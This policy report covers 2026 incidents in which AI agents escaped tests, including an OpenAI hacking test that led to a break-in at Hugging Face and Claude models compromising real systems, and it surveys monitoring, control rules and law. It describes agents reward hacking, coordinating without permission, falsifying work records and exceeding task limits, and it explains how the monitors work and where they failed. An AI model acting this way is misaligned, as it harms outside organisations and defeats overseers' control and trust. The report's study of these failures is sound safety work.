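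Agents also attacked OpenAI's own network, gaining full control of a research cluster on 19 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that they could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. This activity, not the attack on Hugging Face, triggered that day's alert. While investigating, staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the break-in there. OpenAI disclosed its involvement on 21 July.

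Before the break-in, OpenAI therefore had about six weeks to respond to the internal observation in late May and two weeks to respond to the alert of 27 June. It learned what its agents had done only after the victim had stopped them and announced the attack.

### Why the warnings did not stop the test

The staff who responded on 27 June had most of the important facts. They knew that agents were using an improvised message board and moving through the network, and which test was responsible. OpenAI has not published the responders' reasoning. A plausible explanation is that signs of hacking look normal during a hacking test, so staff may have thought the agents were doing roughly what the test required.

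The response in early July was more thorough, but it treated the problem as a server fault. Rebuilding the server removed the message board but not the agents' tendency to create one. OpenAI later noted that the agents that set up the second board had trained while the first was in use. They almost immediately found another way to leave messages.

Teams also failed to share what they knew. The people who saw the board in May had reason to suspect that agents were cooperating without permission, but this information did not reach the leaders who had the authority to stop the tests in July. OpenAI's technical report says that some early signals "could have" prompted an earlier response, while *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary OpenAI published the same day, says "should have". "Should have" is more accurate, at least for 27 June, when staff considered stopping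 the test and decided against it.

### What OpenAI found afterwards

OpenAI concluded that its training had partly taught the models to behave this way. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a program without seeing the original. The agent found a way to reach the original, copied it, and received a high reward. Earning a reward in a way the developer did not intend is known as reward hacking. OpenAI also reviewed a training run that had contributed to the main model in the incident. It found that such probing had become more common as training went on, and that serious cases of unauthorised communication between agents had also increased.

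The test itself made matters worse. None of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some of these were probably impossible. These 198 made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as any other:

(0.93 ÷ 198) ÷ (0.07 ÷ 700) ≈ 47

Difficulty may not explain the whole difference, because agents also worked longer on hard tasks, which gave them more time to find the board. Either way, the agents rarely gave up, and OpenAI had not given them a good reason to do so.

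OpenAI already had software that could have detected this. Its models write out their reasoning as they work, and a second program can check this text for signs of cheating or attempts to bypass security. The company was using such monitors on many of its training runs and on most internal coding work, but not on these tests. OpenAI estimated that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

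That estimate is for the system OpenAI was running in August, after it had improved its monitoring with the incident in mind. The version available in early July might have done worse. An alert would also have helped only if somebody had acted on it, and staff had let the test continue after the alert in June. Still, there was little reason to leave the monitors off. A monitor that only reads the agents' reasoning would not have changed the scores, unlike filters that block hacking, which would have interfered with measuring hacking ability.

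In another experiment, OpenAI gave its models the same instructions and surrounding software as the versions its customers use. The models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym fell by a factor of more than 100 in some cases. These experiments were preliminary, but a fall of that size suggests that the conditions of internal use can make a model much more dangerous than it is in the product sold to customers.

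### The investigation by METR and Redwood Research

OpenAI also invited two outside research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine the agents' behaviour. Their three investigators spent six days at the company and published their findings on the same day as OpenAI. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) estimated that about 1,200 agents had used the main message board between 8 and 13 July. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95 per cent were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model running with reduced safeguards.

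The investigators found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. OpenAI (2026) had first written, on 21 July, that the models broke in to obtain test solutions. But within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. They believed the scoring program would also check how they had obtained the flag, and would reject it if they had not won it in the intended way.

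OpenAI's version of the test did not include that check. The agents could have submitted the flags they already had and received full marks, so the attack gained them nothing. A developer who predicted the agents' behaviour from what would raise their scores would have had no reason to expect an attack.

Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. OpenAI says it trained its models to cooperate with other agents in some settings, which may have made them too willing to accept each other's requests. One agent paused because it had no permission to attack Hugging Face. Within six minutes, another posted a message telling it to go ahead, and the first treated this as authorisation. A minority refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data. Wijk and colleagues looked at 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack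 and found that more than 90 per cent quickly joined it.

Some agents also tried to falsify the records of their own work. At least 20 per cent of the sample showed an interest in doing so, and about 7 per cent altered part of a record. The alterations the investigators found were small experiments aimed at the scoring program, not at human reviewers. They are still worrying because developers rely on such records to learn what a model did.

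The investigators disclosed that OpenAI chose the dates and agreed to seven questions, which left out its safeguards, its own response and the way training had produced the behaviour. OpenAI could also remove confidential information from the report, although the investigators said they had disclosed any removal that was important to their conclusions. They wrote that the risk of discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future had affected some of their decisions about wording.

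The three investigators had too much material to read themselves, so they gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models they were investigating. They found that it made mistakes and often sided with the agents it was reviewing. They saw no sign that it had lied to them but could not rule this out. The broad findings, such as the number of messages, are probably more reliable than the descriptions of what individual agents were thinking.

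A commenter on the LessWrong forum's copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* objected that OpenAI had set very restrictive terms and then taken credit for an independent inquiry. The commenter wanted investigators to have the same kind of access as the US agency that investigates transport accidents. The complaint is fair about the investigation's scope, since nobody outside OpenAI examined why staff let the test continue. It is less fair to the findings, which were in some respects more damaging than the company's first account.

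### Anthropic changes its explanation

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. On 30 July, Anthropic reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that Claude models had gained access to the systems of three organisations. Two of the three had not noticed (Chan, *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage*, 2026). In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, which had happened seven months earlier. It then searched about 481 million records of model activity and found no others as serious.

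Unlike OpenAI's agents, these models did not have to break out of anything. They were attempting hacking exercises that an outside company had built, and the instructions told them that they had no internet access. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributes the mistake to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the testing partner, which left the exercises connected to the real internet. Anthropic assessed the incidents in September:

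| Model | What it did | What Anthropic concluded |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that 15 systems installed, then used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database | The most worrying case; the model disregarded strong evidence that the internet was real |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target, copied user data and deleted records | It knew that the company was real but did not check whether it had permission |
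| An internal research model | Broke into accounts at unrelated organisations | It stopped when it realised they were real, though repeat runs suggested this was partly luck |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into other organisations' systems after it could not abandon its task | Anthropic had not yet examined this case in depth |

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures. The models had written that they were in a simulation, and the company took these statements as sincere. By September, it thought the models' reasoning was biased towards conclusions that let them continue. It also called the models reckless, because they kept pursuing the task when this could cause harm.

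The best evidence for the new explanation came from rerunning the Mythos 5 incident. Researchers restarted the model from various points and changed what it could see. When they made it clearer that the internet was real, the model acknowledged more often that it might do harm, but it attacked about as readily as before. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. If a sincere mistake had been the main cause, weaker evidence should have had more effect. Other copies of Mythos 5, shown the same evidence without the preceding work, were also much more likely to recognise a real system.

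Anthropic then built a simulated version of the exercise. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80 per cent of attempts, while two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in roughly 30 per cent. The newer models may be safer, but they attacked only after their output described their surroundings as simulated, which was correct this time. They could behave better or worse on the real internet.

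Anthropic's findings also suggest some caution about OpenAI's monitoring estimate. One of Anthropic's new monitors, which reviews a model's written reasoning after the event, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's claim to be in a simulation. The monitor caught the other two main incidents, and a separate system that blocks actions as they happen caught such behaviour reliably. Reviewing a model's reasoning works best when the reasoning is honest, and other models may not write as openly about what they are doing as OpenAI's agents did.

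Anthropic believed that none of its incidents would have happened if the exercises had been disconnected from the internet as intended. This is probably true, but OpenAI's agents had no direct internet connection and still found a way out. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers do not expect better security controls alone to prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

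### Incidents outside the sealed tests

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported another case on 4 August. It had been testing Mythos 5 with hacking safeguards off and internet access deliberately allowed. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the test in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. This was an outside evaluation, not internal use, but it gives some idea of how often the behaviour can occur when nothing prevents it. Anthropic's first search had found three incidents among about 141,000 records. Neither figure is a general rate, because the opportunities to do harm were so different.

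In September Anthropic wrote that the worst behaviour was unlikely in ordinary use, when nobody has asked the model to carry out a cyberattack. The next month it reported milder cases from a wider range of evaluations and from its staff's own use of Claude. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds:

- Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server.
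- It submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have.
- It got round a restriction to reach data that required a fee or an access code.
- It got round limits on the tool it used to read web pages.

Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic judged that the effects were minimal and the behaviour much less serious than the earlier break-ins. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company still cut live web access for its internal evaluations. The title of *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites* (Moon, 2026) is stronger than Anthropic's own description. Outsiders cannot easily judge which is fairer, because Anthropic withheld the organisations' names and many of the details. The cases are minor, but they suggest that a model can try to get around a restriction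 even when its task has nothing to do with hacking.

Axios reported in August that Meta had also acknowledged that its models hacked real systems during testing before release. Within about five weeks of OpenAI's first disclosure, three leading developers had admitted to the same kind of failure, so it is hard to blame on one company's carelessness.

METR has documented 44 incidents in which leading companies' agents escaped from tests, fabricated results or did things their users did not want, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. The true number is probably higher. Anthropic found its first three incidents only because another company's disclosure prompted it to look, and its first search missed a fourth.

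## What rules now govern internal use of AI models before release

Before 2026, AI companies wrote most of their safety rules for release. OpenAI's main safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, sorts dangerous capabilities into levels. Under the April 2025 version, a model at the "High" level needed safeguards before customers could use it. Only a model at the top level, "Critical", also needed them during development.

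According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model reaches the Critical level in hacking if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target given only a general goal. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models behind the Hugging Face break-in, was rated only High, and the other was an unreleased research model of about the same size. The framework therefore probably required no special safeguards while OpenAI trained and tested either model.

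OpenAI first used the Critical rating for a later model, Astra. On 7 August the company announced that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the rating on 1 September. By then the company was also applying some of the new safeguards to models rated below Critical.

### Training

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks and receives rewards for success. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company halted some of this training, along with other research, after the break-in. A further pause followed in September:

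| When | What OpenAI stopped | What had to change first |
|---|---|---|
| After the July break-in | Research runs in which a leading model could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet | Staff checked each kind of work separately |
| From 7 August | Work on Astra that lacked stricter security controls | The work had to meet the new security requirements |
| Two weeks, announced on 18 August | Reinforcement learning on the newest models meant for release | Better isolation and wider monitoring |
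| Until 28 August | The largest planned reinforcement learning run | New safety and security requirements |
| 20 September to 1 October | Training and evaluation of the most capable models | Two more independent barriers to the internet |

The September pause began because an agent working on a search task found a gap in the DNS settings, which control how computers look up internet addresses, and used it to send questions to an outside chatbot. In August OpenAI had described network controls under which no single failure would give a model internet access. A month later one faulty setting was apparently enough, so either the work was unfinished or the design was flawed.

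OpenAI's current rules, published on 18 November in *Managing frontier AI risk*, divide a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, with a safety review before each move to the next stage. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that OpenAI now trains its leading models without an internet connection. The company relies on containment and monitoring at this stage because it does not yet trust a model's good behaviour to prevent harm.

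Three barriers surround the work. A sandbox limits what the model can access, a virtual machine separates the job from the underlying computer, and a network boundary cuts the whole cluster off from the internet. OpenAI has groups of its strongest models try to break through them. Testing the barriers this way is better than waiting for an accident, but it misses any weakness those models can't find.

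OpenAI also wants researchers to argue in writing that a training run is safe. This kind of document is called a safety case, and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces it to older safety-critical industries. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September, says structured safety documentation "should be required" before any leading reinforcement learning run continues. But it calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star", and the company was still working on a framework for them, so at that point the documents were closer to a plan than to a test that a run could fail.

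Anthropic has slowed its training too. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Pretraining is the first stage of training, before reinforcement learning, so the delay leaves no partly trained model to guard.

### Testing, alerts and shutdown

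OpenAI now requires its strictest security for any work on hacking, whichever model is involved, because hacking tests often run without the filters that public models have. It also promised to recommend security controls to the outside organisations that run risky tests for it.

The other main requirement is monitoring, which the hacking tests lacked in July. Since August, OpenAI has required it for all reinforcement learning and all evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. For Astra, OpenAI required monitoring whenever the model used tools.

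The monitoring works in steps:

1. A simple detector inspects the model's internal activity each time it produces a piece of text.
2. If the detector finds something suspicious, it passes the case to more powerful automated investigators.
3. These examine the model's actions, its written reasoning and the whole sequence of events.
4. The system aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of finding a concern.
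5. If it suspects that a model has crossed a critical security boundary, it immediately pages the safety, security and research teams.
6. Unless those teams can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the work.

OpenAI estimates that this adds about 20 per cent to the computing cost of running the models it monitors. The sixth step is probably the most valuable. It would have required the staff who let the hacking test continue on 27 June to show that the alarm was false, when it was in fact real.

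The incident on 20 September was an early test of the system. 日本時事新聞 reports that the monitor detected the agent's messages to the chatbot within 15 minutes and a person began investigating three minutes later. Staff stopped the job only after two and a half hours. If the alert had the highest priority, they took far longer than the rule allowed. According to the headline of TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), the company's kill switch failed, which may explain much of the delay.

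OpenAI has since built a central system, the Control Room, that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. It acts on the servers that run the model, so it works even if a researcher forgot to write a stop function into a program. If the Control Room breaks down, the leading models' output also stops. OpenAI is trying to remove the 35-second delay, which occurs because stored copies of the permission to run take time to expire.

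The 35 seconds are counted from when somebody gives the order. Most of the delay in September came while staff were investigating or trying to stop the model, and a faster switch shortens only the time spent trying to stop it. OpenAI has removed the human decision in one case, by having the job stop automatically if a monitor detects that a research model has reached the internet.

### First use by staff

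A model becomes more dangerous to its developer when employees start using it for ordinary work. At OpenAI, the model can then reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and internal systems. The company can no longer rely mainly on isolating the model, because the model needs access to the code to help write it.

Before this step, OpenAI tests how the model behaves and how easy it is to monitor. Some tests check for specific failures, such as bypassing a security restriction. Others replay records of employees' past work with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to see what the new model would have done. Staff versions must also have the same filters against cyberattacks and biological weapons as the public product. This rule closes much of the gap between what employees and customers can do, if OpenAI applies it without exceptions.

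The Astra tests are an example of the evidence such a review can use. OpenAI took the hardest tasks from ExploitGym, the test behind the Hugging Face attack, and added tempting targets in the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, went after the targets in 56 per cent of runs, while Astra never did. In another test, a reviewing program blocked an action, and Astra made no attempt to get round the block. The results are encouraging, though a model that suspected a trap might also have left the targets alone.

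Anthropic held a 24-hour review of Claude Mythos Preview's behaviour before it allowed wide internal use. The review was meant to reduce the risk that the model would damage the company's own systems, but it missed some problems that came to light later. That is unsurprising, because a short review can find only behaviour that is fairly common. Anthropic's first search for break-ins found three in about 141,000 records. If a model caused serious incidents at that rate, reviewers who examined 1,000 sessions would see none about 98 per cent of the time:

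(1 − 3/141,000)^1,000 ≈ 0.98

The real rate depends on the task, and reviewers can choose tasks likely to provoke trouble. Even so, finding no trouble in one day is weak evidence of what will happen when thousands of employees use a model for months.

In its September 2025 framework, Google DeepMind extended its safety-case reviews, which it already held before releases, to large internal deployments of models with advanced abilities in AI research. Meta's February 2025 framework allows only a core research team access to a model at the "high" risk level until the company has reduced the risk. At the "critical" level, Meta stops development if it cannot reduce the risk. All these companies decide for themselves whether a model has reached the level that triggers the rule.

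### Wide use by staff

OpenAI's published stages do not distinguish between a first trial with a few employees and use across the company. The same requirements apply to both, and monitors check all internal use that involves tools, especially for a model copying data out of the company or sending confidential information to someone without permission to see it. Employees who use Codex must normally leave on Auto-Review, a feature that checks risky actions and returns doubtful ones to the user.

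In November, Amodei announced an experiment in which Anthropic will wait 14 days before it uses each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable. The wait gives staff time to notice problems before a model can influence its successors. It is much longer than the one-day Mythos review but still short, since OpenAI's agents used their message board for about two weeks in May before a team saw one doing so.

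Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic also publishes risk reports every few months, covering both internal use and released products. Critics disputed whether it should have reported Mythos Preview sooner, because staff had been using the model for six weeks before the public heard of it. A regular schedule cannot settle this kind of dispute, because a model can enter internal use just after one report and cause harm well before the next.

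### Release

Release opens a model to customers the company doesn't know, so the rules give more weight to deliberate misuse. OpenAI runs further safety tests, publishes the results in a document called a system card, and asks outside organisations to test its most capable models. Staff also review the alerts from internal use for changes in the model's behaviour, and use this evidence in the release decision.

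OpenAI at first let only a small group of testers use Astra for advanced hacking work. It also added a monitor to the public product, much like its internal one, that can stop a task if the model seems to be acting without permission. The company warned that the monitor would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including tasks unrelated to security.

### The White House accord

On 29 September six companies signed voluntary commitments at the White House. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists them as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, which now belongs to SpaceX. Microsoft did not sign. The four commitments centre on internal controls and independent audits, and Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes the approach as self-regulation.

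The companies agreed on dates in December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports five:

| What each company will do | Due by the end of |
|---|---|
| Set up its own staff team to watch over the safety of its models | December 2026 |
| Appoint an auditor from outside the company | December 2026 |
| Publish a plan and timetable for technical safety controls | December 2026 |
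| Put its own minimum standards for those controls into effect | January 2027 |
| Try to convene independent board members to check whether it is complying | January 2027 |

Outsiders will be able to see whether a company has announced an auditor by New Year. But the accord sets no deadline for finishing the audit, and each company writes its own minimum standards, so two companies could both comply while having very different protections.

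### Embedded assessors

In September, after Anthropic had promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company with the access of an employee, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar promise. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four organisations that will do this work. Their assignments differ considerably:

- **Apollo Research** will study whether models try to undermine their developer's control. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months at OpenAI and examine training, evaluations and internal use.
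- **METR** plans to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that the company's own monitors missed.
- **Transluce** will spend six weeks reviewing the tests OpenAI uses to detect deception and reward hacking.
- **Goodfire** will analyse what happens inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

If Apollo's six people work full-time, they will put in a combined total of roughly 500 working days. The three outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face attack had 18 working days in total.

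The assessors still work under much tighter conditions than employees do. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's Slack messages and that only two of the groups seemed free to talk to staff (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). If Apollo is approached by an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance, it must involve the company before having a substantive conversation, which could easily discourage the employees with the most to tell.

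OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Assessors can ask to speak to more people. Tomek Korbak, formerly OpenAI's technical contact for the Hugging Face investigators, accused the company of quietly abandoning Altman's promise. OpenAI had fired Korbak in October, so he has a personal dispute with the company, but the published terms support him on this point. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, is milder, arguing that the assessors are credible and that nobody forced OpenAI to invite them, but that this is not the access Altman promised.

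Assessors' freedom to publish matters as much as their access. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out its terms in unusual detail. Transluce takes no payment. OpenAI approves the staff who take part and decides on requests for more access, and Transluce will report publicly which requests the company refused. Its team will study at least one model that exists only inside OpenAI, but the agreement bars it from publishing any results about such models, which are the ones most directly relevant to the question of internal use.

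The full findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Apollo negotiated somewhat different terms, under which OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information but not a finding that is merely unfavourable. Apollo may use what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

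### What the law requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, came into force on 1 January 2026. Its main duties fall on companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Three of them bear on internal use:

- The company must publish a framework that explains, among other things, how it manages catastrophic risk from its own use of its models, including the risk that a model gets round human oversight.
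- It must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of that risk, every three months or on another reasonable schedule.
- It must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Anyone can read the framework, but the state keeps the summaries and incident reports out of its public records. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation, which is not much for companies of this size.

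The act lets each company choose its own safeguards. Ziosi (2026) explains in *Trust but Verify* that companies hold most of the technical knowledge, so the state trusts them to design their own practices, makes them disclose the evidence, and gives officials the means to check it. Lawmakers chose this approach partly because they did not know enough to write good detailed rules, and they should learn more from the reports.

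SB 53 does give company rules some legal force, because a company that breaks its own published framework can face the penalty. OpenAI has two frameworks. The *Frontier Governance Framework* sets out how OpenAI complies with the law, and covers internal models only in some cases, for the risk that they get round oversight. The *Preparedness Framework* goes beyond the law in places. If OpenAI keeps the 35-second halt or the 30-minute rule out of the *Frontier Governance Framework*, it can probably drop that rule without breaking the law.

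The definition of an incident leaves another gap, because most of the listed kinds require death, injury or catastrophic harm. One kind covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. It is unclear whether the attack on Hugging Face would count, since nobody was injured and the agents mostly altered records to fool a scoring program. Ziosi argues that California still needs to make sure companies report enough about serious incidents.

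New York's RAISE Act follows California's approach and is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. It gives companies 72 hours to report a safety incident and allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois has adopted a similar framework.

The European Union's AI Act places duties on providers of the most capable general-purpose models, which they can show they meet by following a voluntary code of practice. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the code in 2025, while Meta refused. Signatories must assess serious risks throughout a model's life, including development, and send a report on each model to the EU's AI Office. That report is tied to placing the model on the European market, so the code applies less strongly to a model that never leaves the company. The act set 2 August 2026 as the date from which the European Commission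 could fine these providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a large company, that could be far more than California's penalty.

Britain has chosen to set no requirements for now. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), the government's AI Security Institute acknowledges that risks now emerge during development. It proposes to work with developers on good practice that could later become formal standards.

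### Proposals for fuller disclosure

Delaney and colleagues proposed a common report that would satisfy California, New York and the EU. It would cover means, motive and opportunity for both misbehaviour by a model and misuse by an employee. A company would describe what the model can do, why the model or an employee might cause harm, what access each has, and what safeguards are in place. A shared format would save companies work and let officials compare them. But the format would not strengthen a weak argument, and a company could learn to fill in the headings without looking very hard for problems.

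METR's call for independent investigations of serious incidents goes further, because a company would no longer decide alone what went wrong.

Companies have good reasons to resist full publication. A description of how an agent escaped a sandbox could help an attacker or a later model trained on it. Details of a training run are valuable to competitors. Companies may also search less thoroughly if they must publish whatever they find. Anthropic found its first three incidents in a voluntary search, and a company that expected punishment for each discovery might not have looked.

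The objections are stronger against publishing everything than against telling an official or an independent assessor. A company can fix a weakness before describing it, as security researchers commonly do. It can also publish facts that wouldn't help an attacker, such as how many serious alerts it had and how long staff took to stop each job. The worry that disclosure would discourage companies from looking for problems is harder to answer. It would help to penalize concealing an incident much more heavily than having one, but only if somebody has a reasonable chance of discovering the concealment.

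### Which rules an outsider can check

Most of the new company rules are handling rules, though a few include a measurable quantity. The laws mostly require reporting.

| Rule | Type | Status | Who could check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI trains leading models offline | Handling rule | Voluntary | An assessor with access to the network |
| OpenAI pauses work after a severe alert unless staff prove it false within 30 minutes | Handling rule with a time limit | Voluntary | An assessor with the alert records |
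| OpenAI can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds | Measurable limit | Voluntary | Anyone allowed to run a timed test |
| Anthropic waits 14 days before using a new model for capabilities research | Measurable limit | Voluntary | An assessor with records of internal use |
| Companies hire an external auditor by 31 December | Handling rule with a deadline | Voluntary | The public, if the company names the auditor |
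| Companies publish a framework covering internal use | Duty to report | Law in California | Anyone |
| Companies send summaries of internal-use risk | Duty to report | Law in California | State officials |

The legal duties are the easiest to check, but an official who receives a summary on time learns only that the company sent it. The voluntary rules do more to prevent an accident, but outsiders mostly have to trust the company when it says it follows them. Embedded assessors could check some of this themselves if companies let them inspect alert records and measure how long a shutdown takes.

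The measurable limits cover how long a company waits or how quickly it can react. None of them limits the probability that a model will cause serious harm while employees use it, so a company could meet every time limit in the table with a model that is too dangerous to run.

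## Which lessons from radiation carry over to AI models

Writers on AI policy often compare AI with nuclear weapons and nuclear power. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that make this comparison. Many discuss arms races, treaties and international agencies, while newer ones examine how governments keep reactors safe. The earliest history in the review begins with the discovery of nuclear fission in 1938, four decades after X-ray users first received safety advice. The lessons from X-ray and radium work therefore need to be assessed separately.

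Hatz argues that comparing AI with nuclear technology can be useful even when a policy does not transfer, because finding out why teaches us something. This is a reply to critics who say that the two fields are too different. There is also little settled knowledge about AI to use instead. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) finds no stable scientific consensus and notes that most standards for managing AI risk predate today's general-purpose models.

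### How the two hazards differ

A lead screen that stops X-rays will keep stopping them, but AI agents sometimes search for a way around a safeguard. After OpenAI rebuilt the server that its agents had misused in July 2026, the agents were back on the internet within about a day. Closing one route may therefore leave the hazard in place, and a safeguard that worked against one model needs to be tested again with a more capable one.

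Most early victims of radiation were workers, and some were patients. AI can harm outsiders immediately, as it did at Hugging Face, which had no part in OpenAI's test. An X-ray assistant could see the tube and ask for a screen, but an outside company may not know a test is happening. Nuclear work later put outsiders at risk too, and some writers on AI cite those cases as warnings. *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out that Enrico Fermi's team built the first reactor under the stands of a university sports ground in the middle of a major city.

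X-ray burns and radium poisoning harmed people one at a time, so doctors could learn from the first cases before there were thousands. A single AI failure could harm many people at once, for example if a model helped somebody make a biological weapon. *Which Future?* (Nielsen, 2026), a talk on AI risk, opens with the American bomb test of 1954, which spread fallout across the Pacific after an explosion of 15 megatons instead of the 6 its designers expected. The AI incidents of 2026 did far less damage than that test, but nobody can count on the first serious one being small enough to learn from.

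The human body is about as sensitive to radium now as it was in 1917, so committees could spend decades improving their estimate of the same risk. AI models change within months. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, cite a 2024 estimate of one major release about every 110 days. They expect findings about a model to go out of date fastest, and findings about a company's chain of command slowest. OpenAI says safety cases for AI training will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

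Other hazards may resemble AI more than radiation does. Stix and colleagues looked at research on nuclear reactors, among other dangerous work, but focused mostly on biological agents, new chemicals and pesticides. They thought these were most like AI in how fast, widely and irreversibly harm can spread.

AI developers can rerun an incident under different conditions, which radiation researchers could not do with a dial painter's exposure in 1917. Anthropic could restart a model from the middle of an incident, change what it saw, and watch what it did.

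### Ban the dangerous practice before agreeing a limit

Dial painters stopped licking their brushes about 15 years before the first limit on radium in the body, and British guidance banned the hand test 19 years before the first international limit on X-rays. In both cases, people could identify the act that caused the exposure and stop it without knowing how much radiation was dangerous.

The AI counterpart is a practice that gives a model access it does not need for its task and could use to cause harm. Several of the failures of 2026 involved such access. Anthropic's hacking exercises had a live internet connection, although the targets were fictional. OpenAI gave agents the same login to a shared server, although they were supposed to work separately. These arrangements clearly add danger and very little benefit, even without an estimate of how likely a break-in is.

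There was also a case for acting before the accidents. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argued, 18 months before the attack on Hugging Face, that internal use of a powerful model could endanger the public. It recommended testing models earlier instead of adding more tests just before release. This recommendation resembled the Harvard team's advice to the dial painters, which rested on general principles and a likely cause.

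Much of what makes a model dangerous inside a company also makes it useful. A radium-dial painter could still do her job if she shaped her brush with a cloth instead of her lips, but a coding agent cannot do its job without reading the company's code. Banning internal use would be more like banning radium dials, which an American official suggested without success in 1929.

A ban can also fail without anyone noticing. Anthropic's staff mistakenly believed that their exercises were offline, whereas a painter knew when she put the brush in her mouth. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) suggests testing for this directly by telling a capable model to try to escape from the company's real sandboxes and timing how long staff take to notice. The paper also reports that Anthropic runs only some of its internal agents in sandboxes. An evaluator could ask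 whether the others need to run outside them.

This lesson carries over well to needless connections, shared logins and unmonitored tests, if somebody checks that the ban is followed. It offers little guidance on access that a model needs for its work, where Stix and colleagues' proposal is more useful. They propose written rules on who may use an internal model and for what, with wider access only for people who need it.

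### Record exposure, even without a good unit

Hermann Wintz could not work out how much radiation had injured the early X-ray operators, because nobody had recorded where they stood. Film badges later recorded workers' exposure, and these records remained useful even after committees changed the limits.

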